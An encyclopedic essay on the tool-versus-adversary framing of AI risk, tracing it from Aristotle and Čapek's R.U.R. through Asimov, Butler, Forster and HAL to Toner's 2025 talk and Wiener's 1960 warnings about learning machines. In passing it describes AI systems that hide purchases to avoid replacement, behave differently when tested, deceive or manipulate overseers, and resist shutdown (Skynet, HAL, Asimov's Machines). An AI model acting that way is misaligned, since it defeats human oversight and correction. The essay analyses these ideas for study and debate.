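# The tool-or-adversary dichotomy in arguments about AI risk

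## The two pictures of AI and what lies between them

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from one of two pictures, or framings. In the tool framing, an AI system has no aims of its own, so harm comes from its users, its makers or a malfunction. In the adversary framing, a dangerous AI system acts against people's intentions, and people have to defeat or contain it. Each framing suggests which questions to ask about a system, who is responsible and what remedies make sense. The tool-or-adversary dichotomy is the assumption that every AI system fits one of these two framings.

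One of the earliest discussions of automatic tools treats tool and servant as a single idea. Book I of Aristotle's *Politics* (1999 edition), written in the fourth century BC, deals with household management and counts slaves as part of the household's equipment. Aristotle says instruments can be lifeless, like a ship's rudder, or living, like the look-out man, because he considers the servant in any craft a kind of instrument. The slave is "a living possession" in Benjamin Jowett's translation and "an animated instrument" in W. Ellis's. Aristotle then imagines self-moving tools that could replace slaves by doing the same job. If a shuttle could weave by itself, obeying or anticipating what people want, master craftsmen would not need servants, and masters would not need slaves.

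Aristotle describes how a living instrument fails in Book II. He reports that Sparta's Helots, a population of serfs, were always lying in wait for their masters' misfortunes, and that the Penestae of Thessaly had often revolted. Slaves grow insolent when treated leniently, he says, and hate their masters and conspire when treated harshly. He had already given the principle behind this in Book I, where he says that master and slave are friends with a common interest when the bond between them is natural, but that the reverse is true when it rests on law and force. Only the servant in his comparison can rebel, since a shuttle can break but not conspire. When later writers imagined machines as servants, they carried over the idea of rebellion (the word "robot" comes from a Czech play about artificial workers who revolt).

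In a lecture at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the historian Josiah Ober called ancient slavery a prototype of one version of AI. He and the philosopher John Tasioulas later drew on that history in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), where they argue that AI systems should be "intelligent tools" and that nobody should try to create artificial beings with an ethical standing comparable to that of humans. They cite Aristotle's failed defence of slavery as a warning against treating beings with human-like intellects as instruments.

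### Four different contrasts

Writers on AI set the word "tool" against several other words, and the choice changes what they are arguing about.

A servant and a rebel can both understand an order and carry it out, but the rebel refuses to. A hammer is neither, because it can't understand an order.

Tools and agents differ in autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person deciding. Holden Karnofsky, an early participant in the AI safety debate, uses "tool AI" for a system that works out the best action and reports it, and "agent AI" for one that carries it out itself. Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay on controllable AI, still counts a powerful system as a tool if people stay closely involved and make the key decisions, and if guarantees limit whatever it does alone. An agent can be perfectly obedient, as an aircraft's autopilot is.

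A creature, unlike a tool, has a mind, or something enough like one that people must take it into account. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that AI is a "real and mysterious creature", as The Stack reported. The safety researcher Davidad objects to thinking of AI as tool-like because creatures lie to people and tools do not. *Do we have to train AI as a creature* replies that people can learn about such behaviour through digital literacy and still regard AI as a tool. But whether something has a mind is a poor guide to how obedient or autonomous it is. For example, a sheepdog is a creature but mostly does as it is told, and a stock-trading program acts on its own although no one thinks it has a mind.

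The last contrast, between the user as adversary and the AI as adversary, concerns whose intent is bad. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, though some writers reserve the word for systems that do harm knowingly. Clark mocked the idea of a product as an adversary by imagining Ford publishing a paper that listed "Car as an adversary" among its long-term research problems. The remark was about Google DeepMind, and the programmer Willison (2025) reposted it. With a car, only the driver could have bad intent. The contrast also leaves out cases where a system pursues the wrong thing but neither it nor its user means any harm.

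People easily confuse these contrasts because a hammer has no will, autonomy, mind or intent, while the rebellious robot of fiction has all four. Real systems can have one without the others, and then two people can argue past each other. The historian Yuval Harari told an interviewer that AI is an agent and not a tool because it makes decisions and invents ideas by itself, and that it could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, answered that an agent acts with forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines currently lack. Harari's claim is about autonomy and the threat he sees in it, while Margaryan's is about minds, so both could be right. A system might have no intentions in Margaryan's sense and still place orders that nobody reviewed.

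### One overspend, two explanations

The media scholar Robert Entman gave framing its standard definition in *Framing* (1993). To frame something is to pick out some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, so as to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described a programme as certain to save 200, 72 per cent of subjects preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 would die, 22 per cent preferred it. Metaphors for AI are selective in the same way. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) points out that talk of an AI "race" emphasises speed and overshadows safety and ethics.

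How people picture computers has influenced research. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Soviet ideologists of the 1950s rejected the analogy between people and machines, and the dominant view in Soviet science became that computers were only "tools to think with". Soviet attention moved to managing large, complex systems. The United States, by contrast, later put $1 billion into a ten-year military programme to build "machines that think". The same review lists 55 analogies for AI in current use, including tool, slave, agent, animal and alien, so there are many alternatives to the tool and the adversary.

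An invented case shows how the two framings affect an argument. A retailer connects an AI purchasing system to its suppliers and bank account, and tells it to prevent shortages and spend sensibly. Three months later, the shelves are full and the company has spent 40 per cent more than it planned.

Someone who sees AI as a tool looks for a human decision behind the overspend. The manager may have written a vague instruction, the engineers may have given the system too much freedom to make payments, or the vendor may have sold a faulty product. One of these people is to blame, and the remedy is a clearer instruction, a spending cap or a refund. Crul (2023) observes in *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse* that people who see AI as a tool ask what it is for and how to use it well, and set its other features aside. A technical argument for doing so comes from *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique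 of how governments define AI agents. It claims that an agent's instructions, its permissions and the software around it strictly bound its behaviour. On that view, regulators who describe an agent forming intentions by itself are describing something that does not exist.

Under the adversary framing, the investigator examines the system instead, and may suspect that it is stockpiling goods and building up supplier accounts to make itself harder to replace. This suspicion rests on instrumental convergence, the argument that capable agents with very different final goals will share intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. On this view, the system is to blame, along with whoever gave it access to a bank account. The remedy is to switch it off, search its records for deception and keep any successor under guard.

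Suppose instead that the developers trained the system on a score that dropped sharply with every empty shelf and barely moved with price. Such a score is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out. The system learned to buy early and in large quantities. It never exceeded its permissions, and it reported every order honestly.

The tool account has some use here. A spending cap is easy to add, it takes effect the same day, and somebody is answerable for having left it out. But permissions only determine which orders the system can place, not which of the thousands of permitted orders it will choose. Under the cap, it will keep over-ordering until the money runs out, perhaps on the wrong goods. The adversary account would fit if the system had hidden its purchases. Since it hid nothing, investigators who look only for deception will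 either clear it, and the overspending will continue, or scrap a system that did most of its job well.

Both accounts also cover only one company. If competing retailers run similar systems, each has a reason to order ahead of the rest, prices rise, and all of them overspend. This is a structural risk, meaning harm that comes from incentives and interactions among many actors and that correcting one person or system would not prevent.

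### Three possibilities in between

A partially aligned system shares only some human aims, or shares them only in some situations. The purchasing system aims to keep the shelves full, as the retailer wants, but gives very little weight to saving money. Another system might spend carefully in ordinary weeks and recklessly whenever a shortage looms, so a test in an ordinary week would not reveal the problem.

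A system is collaborative but misaligned when it works with people or other systems toward a goal that differs from the one people intended. The purchasing system might answer all the staff's questions, accept corrections politely and reach quick agreements with a supplier's sales system, all in order to buy too much. Its cooperation is part of the problem because it gives the staff no reason to look closer.

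Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any takeover. A retailer, for example, hands purchasing to AI, then pricing, then budgets, and its competitors do the same to avoid losing money. In *Import AI 410*, Clark lists the gradual and eventually total disempowerment of humans among the feared outcomes that move people to work in AI policy.

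Even committed defenders of the tool framing describe something close to slow disempowerment. Margaryan warns that people may come to depend on AI tools, and on the logic built into them, in ways that diminish their autonomy. The Cosmos Institute's *Tool or Tyrant* accepts Ober and Tasioulas's "intelligent tool" but still names "soft despotism", a weakening of human autonomy by centralising forces, as the main fear. The tool framing is more evident in Margaryan's recommendation that people be vigilant about dependence and put the human back at the centre. Vigilance might help a careful user, but it would do little for a retailer whose competitors have all automated.

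### Will AI remain a tool?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, treats the nature of AI as an open technical question, while defenders of each framing usually treat it as settled. Her talk of 30 May 2025, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025), covered three disagreements about how the technology will develop: how far current methods can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether future systems will still basically be tools. She set aside forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive and estimates of the odds of catastrophe, which she finds less productive.

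Toner asked people who doubt the tool view to take time to consider it first, because she considers it a very reasonable starting point. Most technologies are tools, as were nearly all AI systems at the time of her talk, and societies have experience with tools. She cited the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who expects future systems to stay safe because people set their objectives and guardrails. If they are right, the problem is much simpler, because an AI system's own goals hardly matter and people can focus on who is using it and for what. They would still have to worry about malfunctions, but that is a familiar problem.

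But Toner also described three features of AI that ordinary tools lack. Engineers assemble a smartphone from components they understand, whereas AI developers run an optimisation procedure over data to adjust billions of numbers, then test the result. Researchers therefore say that AI is grown, not built, and The Decoder reports that Clark makes the same comparison. Some systems had also begun to show situational awareness, meaning that they take account of the situation they are in. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it defeats the test's purpose, whereas a phone doesn't change its behaviour when an engineer tests whether it survives in water. Finally, companies have strong incentives to build general systems that carry out long, complicated tasks with little review, and Toner thought "tool" would stop making sense for such systems. She acknowledged that they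 might prove infeasible or that people might decide not to build them.

These reasons are not equally relevant to the dispute. Developers may not know what a system has learned because they grow it, but a poorly understood medicine is still a tool of the doctor who prescribes it. Situational awareness is more directly relevant, because the tool view relies on testing to find malfunctions. The commercial argument is only about autonomy. It would hold even if AI systems never had minds, and it gives no reason to expect hostility.

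Toner closed with a middle position between the tool and the "second species" that some people foresee. AI might come to resemble a self-sustaining optimisation process, such as a market or a bureaucracy. People don't pick up a market, use it and put it down as they would a tool. A market is not necessarily a being or a mind either, but it still makes sense to ask what it optimises for and what it is likely to do next. Toner published a written version in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, a month later, and in the subtitle she asked whether thinking of AI as a tool "will keep making sense". That question is about whether a description is useful, and the answer can differ from one system to the next.

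The comparison with markets and bureaucracies suits proxy objectives and structural risk well. People who dislike what a market produces usually change its rules and incentives rather than look for a villain or a broken part. The comparison also suits gradual disempowerment, but the AI case is harder because markets and bureaucracies have so far run on human labour, and workers can refuse. It fits the retailer's purchasing system poorly in the first month, when the owner can easily switch the system off. It fits much better after five years, when the old purchasing staff are gone and the suppliers' systems are tuned to its orders.

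## Servants and rebels in fiction

Writers had imagined both obedient and rebellious machines in detail before anyone built an electronic computer. The most influential example is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which came out in Prague in 1920 and in English in 1923, and which introduced the word "robot". Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef, a painter, in a newspaper piece that Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) reproduces in English. Čapek recalled telling Josef that he needed a name for artificial workers and that "Laboři" seemed too literal, and Josef suggested "Roboti".

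Dictionaries usually derive the word "robot" from the Czech *robota*, which could mean drudgery or the days of labour that serfs owed their lords. Bolton (2024), in *Prove You're Not a Robot*, thinks it more likely that Josef Čapek was replacing a Latin root with a Slavic one. But Bolton also shows that Josef's brother Karel was thinking about forced labour. Six months before the play came out, Karel reviewed a book about work, mentioned *robota* alongside slavery, and described machines as "slaves of iron" that had made human slaves unnecessary. Aristotle had similarly imagined that a self-moving shuttle would remove the need for slaves.

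### The revolt in *R.U.R.*

Čapek sets the play on an island where a company makes workers out of a synthetic living substance. Old Rossum, who discovered the substance, wanted to create a man to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted a product, so he left out everything a worker could do without, such as playing the piano or going for walks. A robot costs 150 dollars with clothes included, does the work of two and a half people and, according to the managers, has no will of its own. Helena Glory arrives on behalf of the Humanity League to free the robots, but she mistakes a robot typist for a girl and the managers for robots. Harry Domin, the general manager, offers to have the typist cut open to prove she is a robot, and the typist does not object.

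In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, a robot will occasionally throw down whatever it is holding, stand still and gnash its teeth. Domin and the other managers call this "Robot's Cramp", consider it a breakdown in the mechanism and send the robot to the stamping mill. Helena, who wants to liberate the robots, thinks it is a soul, or perhaps a kind of revolt. Meanwhile, Dr Gall, the head physiologist, is giving the robots nerves for pain so that they will stop breaking their fingers in the machinery.

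Ten years later, Helena is married to Domin. American workers have smashed the robots that replaced them, people have armed the robots against the workers, and governments have then turned robots into soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders, and that another week has passed without a human birth. Helena wants to shut the factory and get everyone away, so she burns the only copies of Rossum's formula. The mail boat then arrives on time, carrying only leaflets in which the robots' new organisation orders all robots to kill mankind, spare the factories and go back to work.

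The robots surround the house. Busman, the business manager, tries to buy them off with half a billion in cash and dies on the electrified fence. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, the builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. But without the formula they cannot make more robots, and eight million of them wear out within a year. In the epilogue two robots, Primus and another Helena, each offer to die in place of the other, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

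During the siege the managers argue about who is to blame. Hallemeier, who trains the robots, blames only the robots. Gall blames himself, because three years earlier he secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more irritable and more like people. Helena confesses that she asked him to, hoping that robots who resembled humans would not hate them. Busman calculates that Gall altered only one robot in a million. He says the real cause is the number of robots, which is determined by demand rather than by the management. Gall also blames Europe for teaching robots to fight. Alquist blames everyone in the room, himself included, for pursuing profit and progress.

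The plot supports most of these explanations. Gall's changes produce a leader, Radius, who refuses to work and wants to be "master over people". But a few hundred altered robots could not have conquered the world without millions of ordinary ones and the weapons governments had given them. No one person could have stopped production, either. Gall tells Helena that the universities had petitioned for limits, but the shareholders refused, governments wanted larger armies and manufacturers kept ordering. Busman had predicted that any factory that did not buy robots would fail. The retailers who automate purchasing because their competitors have are in the same position as those factories, and the risk is structural in both cases.

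Jordan points out in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* that humanity in *R.U.R.* is already dying out before the revolt begins. Nobody in the play can fully explain why births have stopped, but Gall connects it with people becoming superfluous. If the robots had gone on obeying orders, the human race would still have ended, only more slowly.

Čapek thought people misremembered his play. Jerz (1999), in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an online guide to the play, quotes him telling critics who dwelt on the robots that he had been "much more interested in men". One of those critics was G. K. Chesterton, who assumed the play was about industry and capitalism, according to The Spectator's (1923) report of a debate in a London theatre. In 1935, after reading about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world, Čapek protested in a newspaper column, *The Author of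 the Robots Defends Himself*, that his own robots were a product of chemistry. He rejected "with outright horror" the thought that rebellion could ever awaken in cogwheels, and so agreed with Aristotle that only something living could rebel.

### Asimov's safeguards

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, disliked the plot that *R.U.R.* had helped to establish. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained that science fiction had told the same story over and over, in which a robot destroys its inventor. He called the fear of such machines the "Frankenstein complex". He saw robots as industrial products that engineers would make safe, as they put hilts on knives and insulation on wires.

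The label is a little unfair to Mary Shelley. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) explains that *Frankenstein* (1818) has no faulty product in it. The creature turns to murder only after people reject him, and he kills again after Frankenstein breaks a promise to build him a companion. A better safeguard would not have helped, because the creature's complaint is about how people treat him.

In Asimov's stories, the manufacturer builds the Three Laws of Robotics into every robot's brain as a safeguard. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Because the laws are ranked, a robot should sacrifice itself if told to but refuse an order to hurt someone.

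Most of Asimov's plots depend on these laws going wrong, even though a robot that followed them sounds like an ideal tool. In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to keep their station cool enough to live in. They give the order casually, so it carries little weight. Speedy was expensive, so his makers had strengthened his Third Law, which makes him avoid the danger near the selenium pool. At a certain distance from the pool, the order and the Third Law balance, and Speedy circles it while the engineers' time runs out. One of them finally walks into the heat, putting himself in danger so that the First Law will override everything else.

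In "Liar!" (1941), a robot called Herbie can read minds. He knows that the truth would hurt people's feelings, and he counts hurt feelings as harm, so he tells everyone what they want to hear. He falsely assures the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague loves her, and when she finds out, she suffers far more than if he had told her the truth. Herbie means well by any ordinary standard. In the vocabulary of AI safety, he is collaborative but misaligned, because he protects people from immediate distress when his makers wanted him to protect them from harm.

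Wilks (2019) writes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* that all commentators find the Three Laws inadequate for restraining an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. Asimov himself published stories in which the laws fail. In these stories, engineers can correct many of the failures once they understand them, which gives some support to the tool framing. But the engineers need to know that something has gone wrong, and in Asimov's most ambitious story on the subject they are not supposed to find out.

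In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four enormous computers called the Machines run the world economy, and war and hunger have ended. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about small errors, such as a surplus of steel and a late canal. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions. Calvin tells him that the Machines have allowed for this disobedience and that the errors are deliberate. The Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Since humanity would suffer without them, they arrange minor failures that remove their opponents from positions of influence. They do not explain this because the explanation would hurt people's pride.

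Byerley is appalled that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin calls the result wonderful. She replies that mankind never had a say, because economic forces and the fortunes of war had always decided, and that the Machines at least understand those forces. Her argument works if people want only good outcomes from self-government, since the Machines provide them. If people also want to be able to change course, they have lost an ability they still had to some degree under markets, which they could regulate. Nobody in Asimov's story can regulate the Machines, so people have been disempowered without any takeover.

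### Decline without a revolt

Long before Asimov, Samuel Butler imagined people losing control to machines that never attack them. In 1863, while he was a sheep farmer in New Zealand, he sent a half-satirical letter called "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and that people were becoming more subservient to them every day, as more workers spent their lives tending them. He expected machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

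Butler developed the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has scrapped nearly all its modern machinery after a civil war. A scholar there had argued that machines don't need to reproduce by themselves because people build them, just as clover depends on bees to reproduce. People could not give up machines altogether, since they would die within weeks. The scholar feared that the servant would become the master by steps too small for anyone to notice. Butler also gives a good argument to a rival author, who holds that machines are only extra limbs and that a spade just makes the arm longer. This is an early and very clear version of the tool framing. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, finds that takeover was the dominant fear among such early writers, but that some proposed cooperative alliances between people and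 machines. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, later drew on Butler in his own warnings.

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is set long after people have come to depend on the Machine. Everyone lives alone in an underground room, where buttons bring food, music and conversation by video. When the Machine begins to fail, people complain to a committee about the faulty music and foul air, then get used to them. Each technician understands one part of the Machine and nobody understands the whole. When it stops completely, the people underground die. Someone using the tool framing would correctly call this a malfunction, but it was fatal only because people could no longer repair the Machine or live without it.

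In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), humanoid robots arrive in an American town with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They carry it out perfectly and never rebel. They do the driving because it is dangerous, and they keep people away from kitchen knives and tools. They also treat unhappiness as a harm, so they operate on the brains of people who can't adjust. Underhill, a salesman, watches them do this to their own inventor, who had hoped to destroy them and who wakes up contented. In the end Underhill pretends to be happy and sits with his hands folded, because the robots have left him nothing to do.

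The humanoids' directive resembles Asimov's First Law, including its ban on allowing harm through inaction. A robot that must prevent all harm has a reason to forbid almost everything, and a duty to obey doesn't stop it if safety always comes first. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) groups Williamson's robots with the supercomputer in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which imprisons humanity to end conflict. Their goals are alike, but Colossus seizes power by threatening nuclear attack, whereas Williamson's characters at first welcome the humanoids into their homes. People watching for an enemy would therefore have resisted Colossus much sooner than the humanoids.

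### Did fiction offer only two roles?

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will no longer need one another. They hope to use AI to gain power over others, but fear that it will rise up against them.

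Only the last pair closely matches the tool-or-adversary dichotomy. Underhill's idleness is a case of obsolescence, and Forster's people in their separate rooms no longer need one another. So the claim that fiction offered only two roles is false, but it contains some truth. Cave and Dihal find that control connects each hope to its fear, and whether people have control is a recurring theme even though they lose it in different ways. Cave and Dihal also argue that these perceptions can influence how people develop and regulate AI, but that is a claim about readers and needs separate evidence.

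Rebels in fiction are not always adversaries. Dihal (2020), in *Enslaved Minds*, compares fictional robot uprisings with the history of slave revolts. She argues that replacing muscles with machines raises no question of justice towards the machines, but giving them mental faculties does. If human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too. Her examples are *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels. The artificial people in *Blade Runner* live for only four years and want more time, and their leader finally saves the policeman hunting him. In Walton's novels, Socrates discovers that a city's worker robots can think, and they eventually become citizens.

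Dihal's comparison makes the humans responsible for the conflict and suggests emancipation as a remedy, whereas the adversary framing suggests containment. The comparison works only if the machines have minds and can be wronged by slavery. It would not help anyone deal with Williamson's humanoids, who do not want to be free, or with a purchasing system that orders too much.

In some stories, the AI neither serves humans nor attacks them. In the film *Her* (2013), virtual assistants form intimate relationships with many people. *Classification Schemas* counts this among the mildest fictional failures because most of those people are better off for it. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, the supercomputer in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* stops helping humans win wars because it considers war illogical.

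### HAL 9000 and the Terminator

Despite this variety, people discussing AI risk usually mention two films. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* describes the *Terminator* series as the model for most shows about AI failure, in which a huge AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. In *Artificial Stupidity*, the literary scholar Falk (2020) goes further and argues that "Frankenstein Syndrome", the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape control, dominates public debate. The two-role claim therefore describes the stories people cite much more accurately than it describes fiction as a whole.

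HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a poor example of a rebel. HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter, reports a fault that does not exist, and kills most of the crew after reading the lips of two astronauts who are planning to disconnect it. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, the mission's planners had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from those two men, although its makers had designed it to give accurate information. Wilks stresses that HAL had a fixed goal unknown to its passengers and reached the decision to kill them by calculating consequences. On either account, HAL is still trying to complete the mission. Wilks suspects that HAL also inspired the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of an AI that cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong, and he means this as a criticism.

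*The Terminator* (1984) comes much closer to the pure adversary. The American military puts its defences under the control of a computer network called Skynet, which decides that all people are a threat, starts a nuclear war and sends robots to kill the survivors. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that this malevolent kind of AI has crowded out subtler ones such as HAL, and notes that serious writers on the risks worry more about AI that is indifferent to people. But even Skynet has a motive that safety researchers take seriously. In *Terminator 2* (1991), it attacks when its operators panic and try to switch it off.

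These films probably became the usual references because they are easy to picture and explain. Each has a single named machine that turns on people at a definite moment, whereas Forster's people become helpless gradually. Hollywood also tends to add a fight where the source had none. The film *I, Robot* (2004) borrows the title of the Asimov collection that includes "The Evitable Conflict", and its central computer, VIKI, reasons much as the Machines do, concluding that it must protect humanity from itself. But VIKI sends an army of robots into the streets, while Asimov's Machines only adjust some production figures, and a few men lose their jobs as a result.

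## Norbert Wiener, Arthur Samuel and the machine as slave

In September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to the head of American war research to offer his help. He spent the next few years on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and that work led him to cybernetics, his science of control and communication in animals and machines. By 1960 he was warning that learning machines could escape their makers' control. Unlike the machines in Čapek's and Asimov's fiction, his main example was real. It was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who published a refutation within months.

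### The enemy pilot

A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, so a gunner would miss if he aimed at the plane's current position or assumed that it would fly straight ahead. Wiener's predictor used radar to follow a plane for several tens of seconds, described its movements statistically and estimated where it would be when the shell arrived. The device had to start again with each plane, because one pilot's record was little use for predicting another's. It never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, the historian of science Peter Galison explains in the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, Wiener's sponsors thought the work insufficiently practical, so they did not renew his contract. But officials who saw the short predictions found them uncanny, and Wiener believed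 he had reproduced something of human intention in a machine.

Galison had made this argument in a 1994 article, also called "The Ontology of the Enemy". He holds that cybernetics took its model of another mind from an opponent. The Allies had other pictures of the enemy, such as the racist image of the Japanese as subhuman and the faceless population of a city far below a bomber. Wiener's enemy was cold-blooded and rational, and the gunners knew him only through the movements of his plane. Wiener therefore treated pilot and plane together as a servomechanism, a self-correcting device like a thermostat or a guided torpedo. The "servo" in servomechanism means slave, as Mindell (1996) notes in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering. Wiener then analysed the Allied gunner in the same way, and the model he had built for an enemy came to be applied to everyone.

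In 1943 Wiener and two colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that this ruled out nothing, and asked whether weighting the rim of a roulette wheel with lead would make the wheel purposeful. Wiener and a colleague accepted that it would, but they called such a wheel passive and a guided missile active. On Wiener's view, a sailor who says that a guided torpedo is trying to hit his boat is right, even though nobody is inside steering it. The definition lets people ask what a machine is pursuing without first deciding whether it has a mind.

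Other historians give the enemy pilot a smaller role. Mindell traces feedback engineering before 1940 through naval gunnery, autopilots, telephone amplifiers and electric power grids. He also points out that Wiener worked on only two of the eighty control projects his sponsor funded. Engineers at the Sperry company, which made autopilots and gun controls, already saw their own operators as "human servomechanisms". Sperry therefore applied the model to its own side first, which reverses Galison's order. But much of Sperry's work was also military, so the evidence casts more doubt on the importance of the enemy than on the importance of war.

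In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering credits Wiener's friend, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, with erasing the difference between machines, animals and humans in the 1943 paper. Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) follows British cyberneticians into psychiatry, management and music. A review of that book, *Cybernetics in Action*, concludes that the study of adaptation had less to do with the military than with places such as the asylums of the anti-psychiatry movement. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in a text that Schultz (1999) posted to a mailing list, stresses Wiener's humanist values. After the war, Wiener opposed nuclear weapons and refused all military research. Galison concedes that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used feedback to study society, was not trying to kill anyone with torpedoes. Galison's argument convincingly explains where Wiener found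 one picture of the mind, but it explains much less about cybernetics as a whole.

Wiener also distinguished between two kinds of opponent. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes a 1950 passage in which he asks whether the disorder that scientists struggle against is a Manichaean or an Augustinian devil. A Manichaean devil wants to win, so it bluffs and changes its strategy, while an Augustinian devil is only an absence of order. Nature is the Augustinian kind, because its laws may be hard to find but it doesn't try to mislead anyone or change the laws once they are found.

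The distinction between Augustinian and Manichaean devils affects what engineers should do about a dangerous machine. They can find and correct the flaw in an Augustinian machine, but with a Manichaean one they also have to consider whether it wanted them to find that flaw. The adversary framing assumes a Manichaean devil. Wiener's own predictor treated the pilot more like nature, since it relied on his next few seconds of flight resembling his last few. Nearly all the dangers in Wiener's 1960 article are also Augustinian, and he did not go on to describe machines as enemies, whatever cybernetics owed to an enemy.

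### Checkers, bottles and war games

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argues that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, which makes them both effective and dangerous. A machine can do this without being more intelligent than people, if it finishes a task before anyone understands how it is doing it. Wiener is arguing against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does. He thinks this belief has led people to dismiss Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

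Wiener's evidence is the checkers program. The simplest game-playing machine gives a numerical weight to each of several factors, such as pieces gained, mobility and command of the board. It adds up the weighted factors for every legal move and plays the move with the highest total. Its style never changes, so an opponent who finds a trick can use it again. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights best correspond to the winning games, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a machine was clearly better at checkers than the person who had programmed it. He concludes that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

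Samuel could still turn off the computer, and his program did nothing except play checkers, but he could no longer foresee its moves. Wiener argues that this can become dangerous outside the game, because learning leaves the operator unable to follow many stages of a machine's reasoning, and the operator may not foresee harm in time to prevent it. Some failures are easier to fix, such as the checkers machines' clumsiness at finishing off a beaten opponent. They used the same strategy throughout the game, and Wiener explains that a separate strategy for the endgame could correct this. He also passes on his friends' estimate that machines would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. The computer Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, just within that range.

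Wiener argues that an off switch is not enough, because the people in charge of a very fast machine could have the power to stop it but not the information to know when. He compares them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand because he can no longer sense the position of his body. Wiener's example is a factory that its owner has programmed to produce as many bottles as possible. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the stock of unsaleable bottles may have bankrupted him. The retailer whose purchasing system over-orders has much the same problem.

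Wiener's other example is nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch. They could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime. They would have to train on war games, which award points. If the points did not match what the country wanted, a machine entirely loyal to its own side might still find a policy that won on points and sacrificed everything else, including national survival. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the article as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines, at a time when both nuclear weapons and automation were spreading. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

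The number of bottles and the score in the war game are both proxy objectives. A proponent of the tool framing can fairly say that a person chose each one and is responsible for the result. Wiener would not have disputed this, but he was asking whether that person would notice the mistake in time.

### The slave who steers his master

In a passage headed "Man and Slave", Wiener argues that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. A master wants a slave who is obedient and also intelligent enough to help, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagines a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman, and says that such slaves must often have dominated their masters' actions instead of obeying their wishes. As machines become more capable, he adds, the catastrophe that Butler foresaw comes nearer.

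Wiener gives no historical case, and his analogy is incomplete. The Greek slave had a reason to manipulate his owner because he had interests of his own, which a machine may lack.

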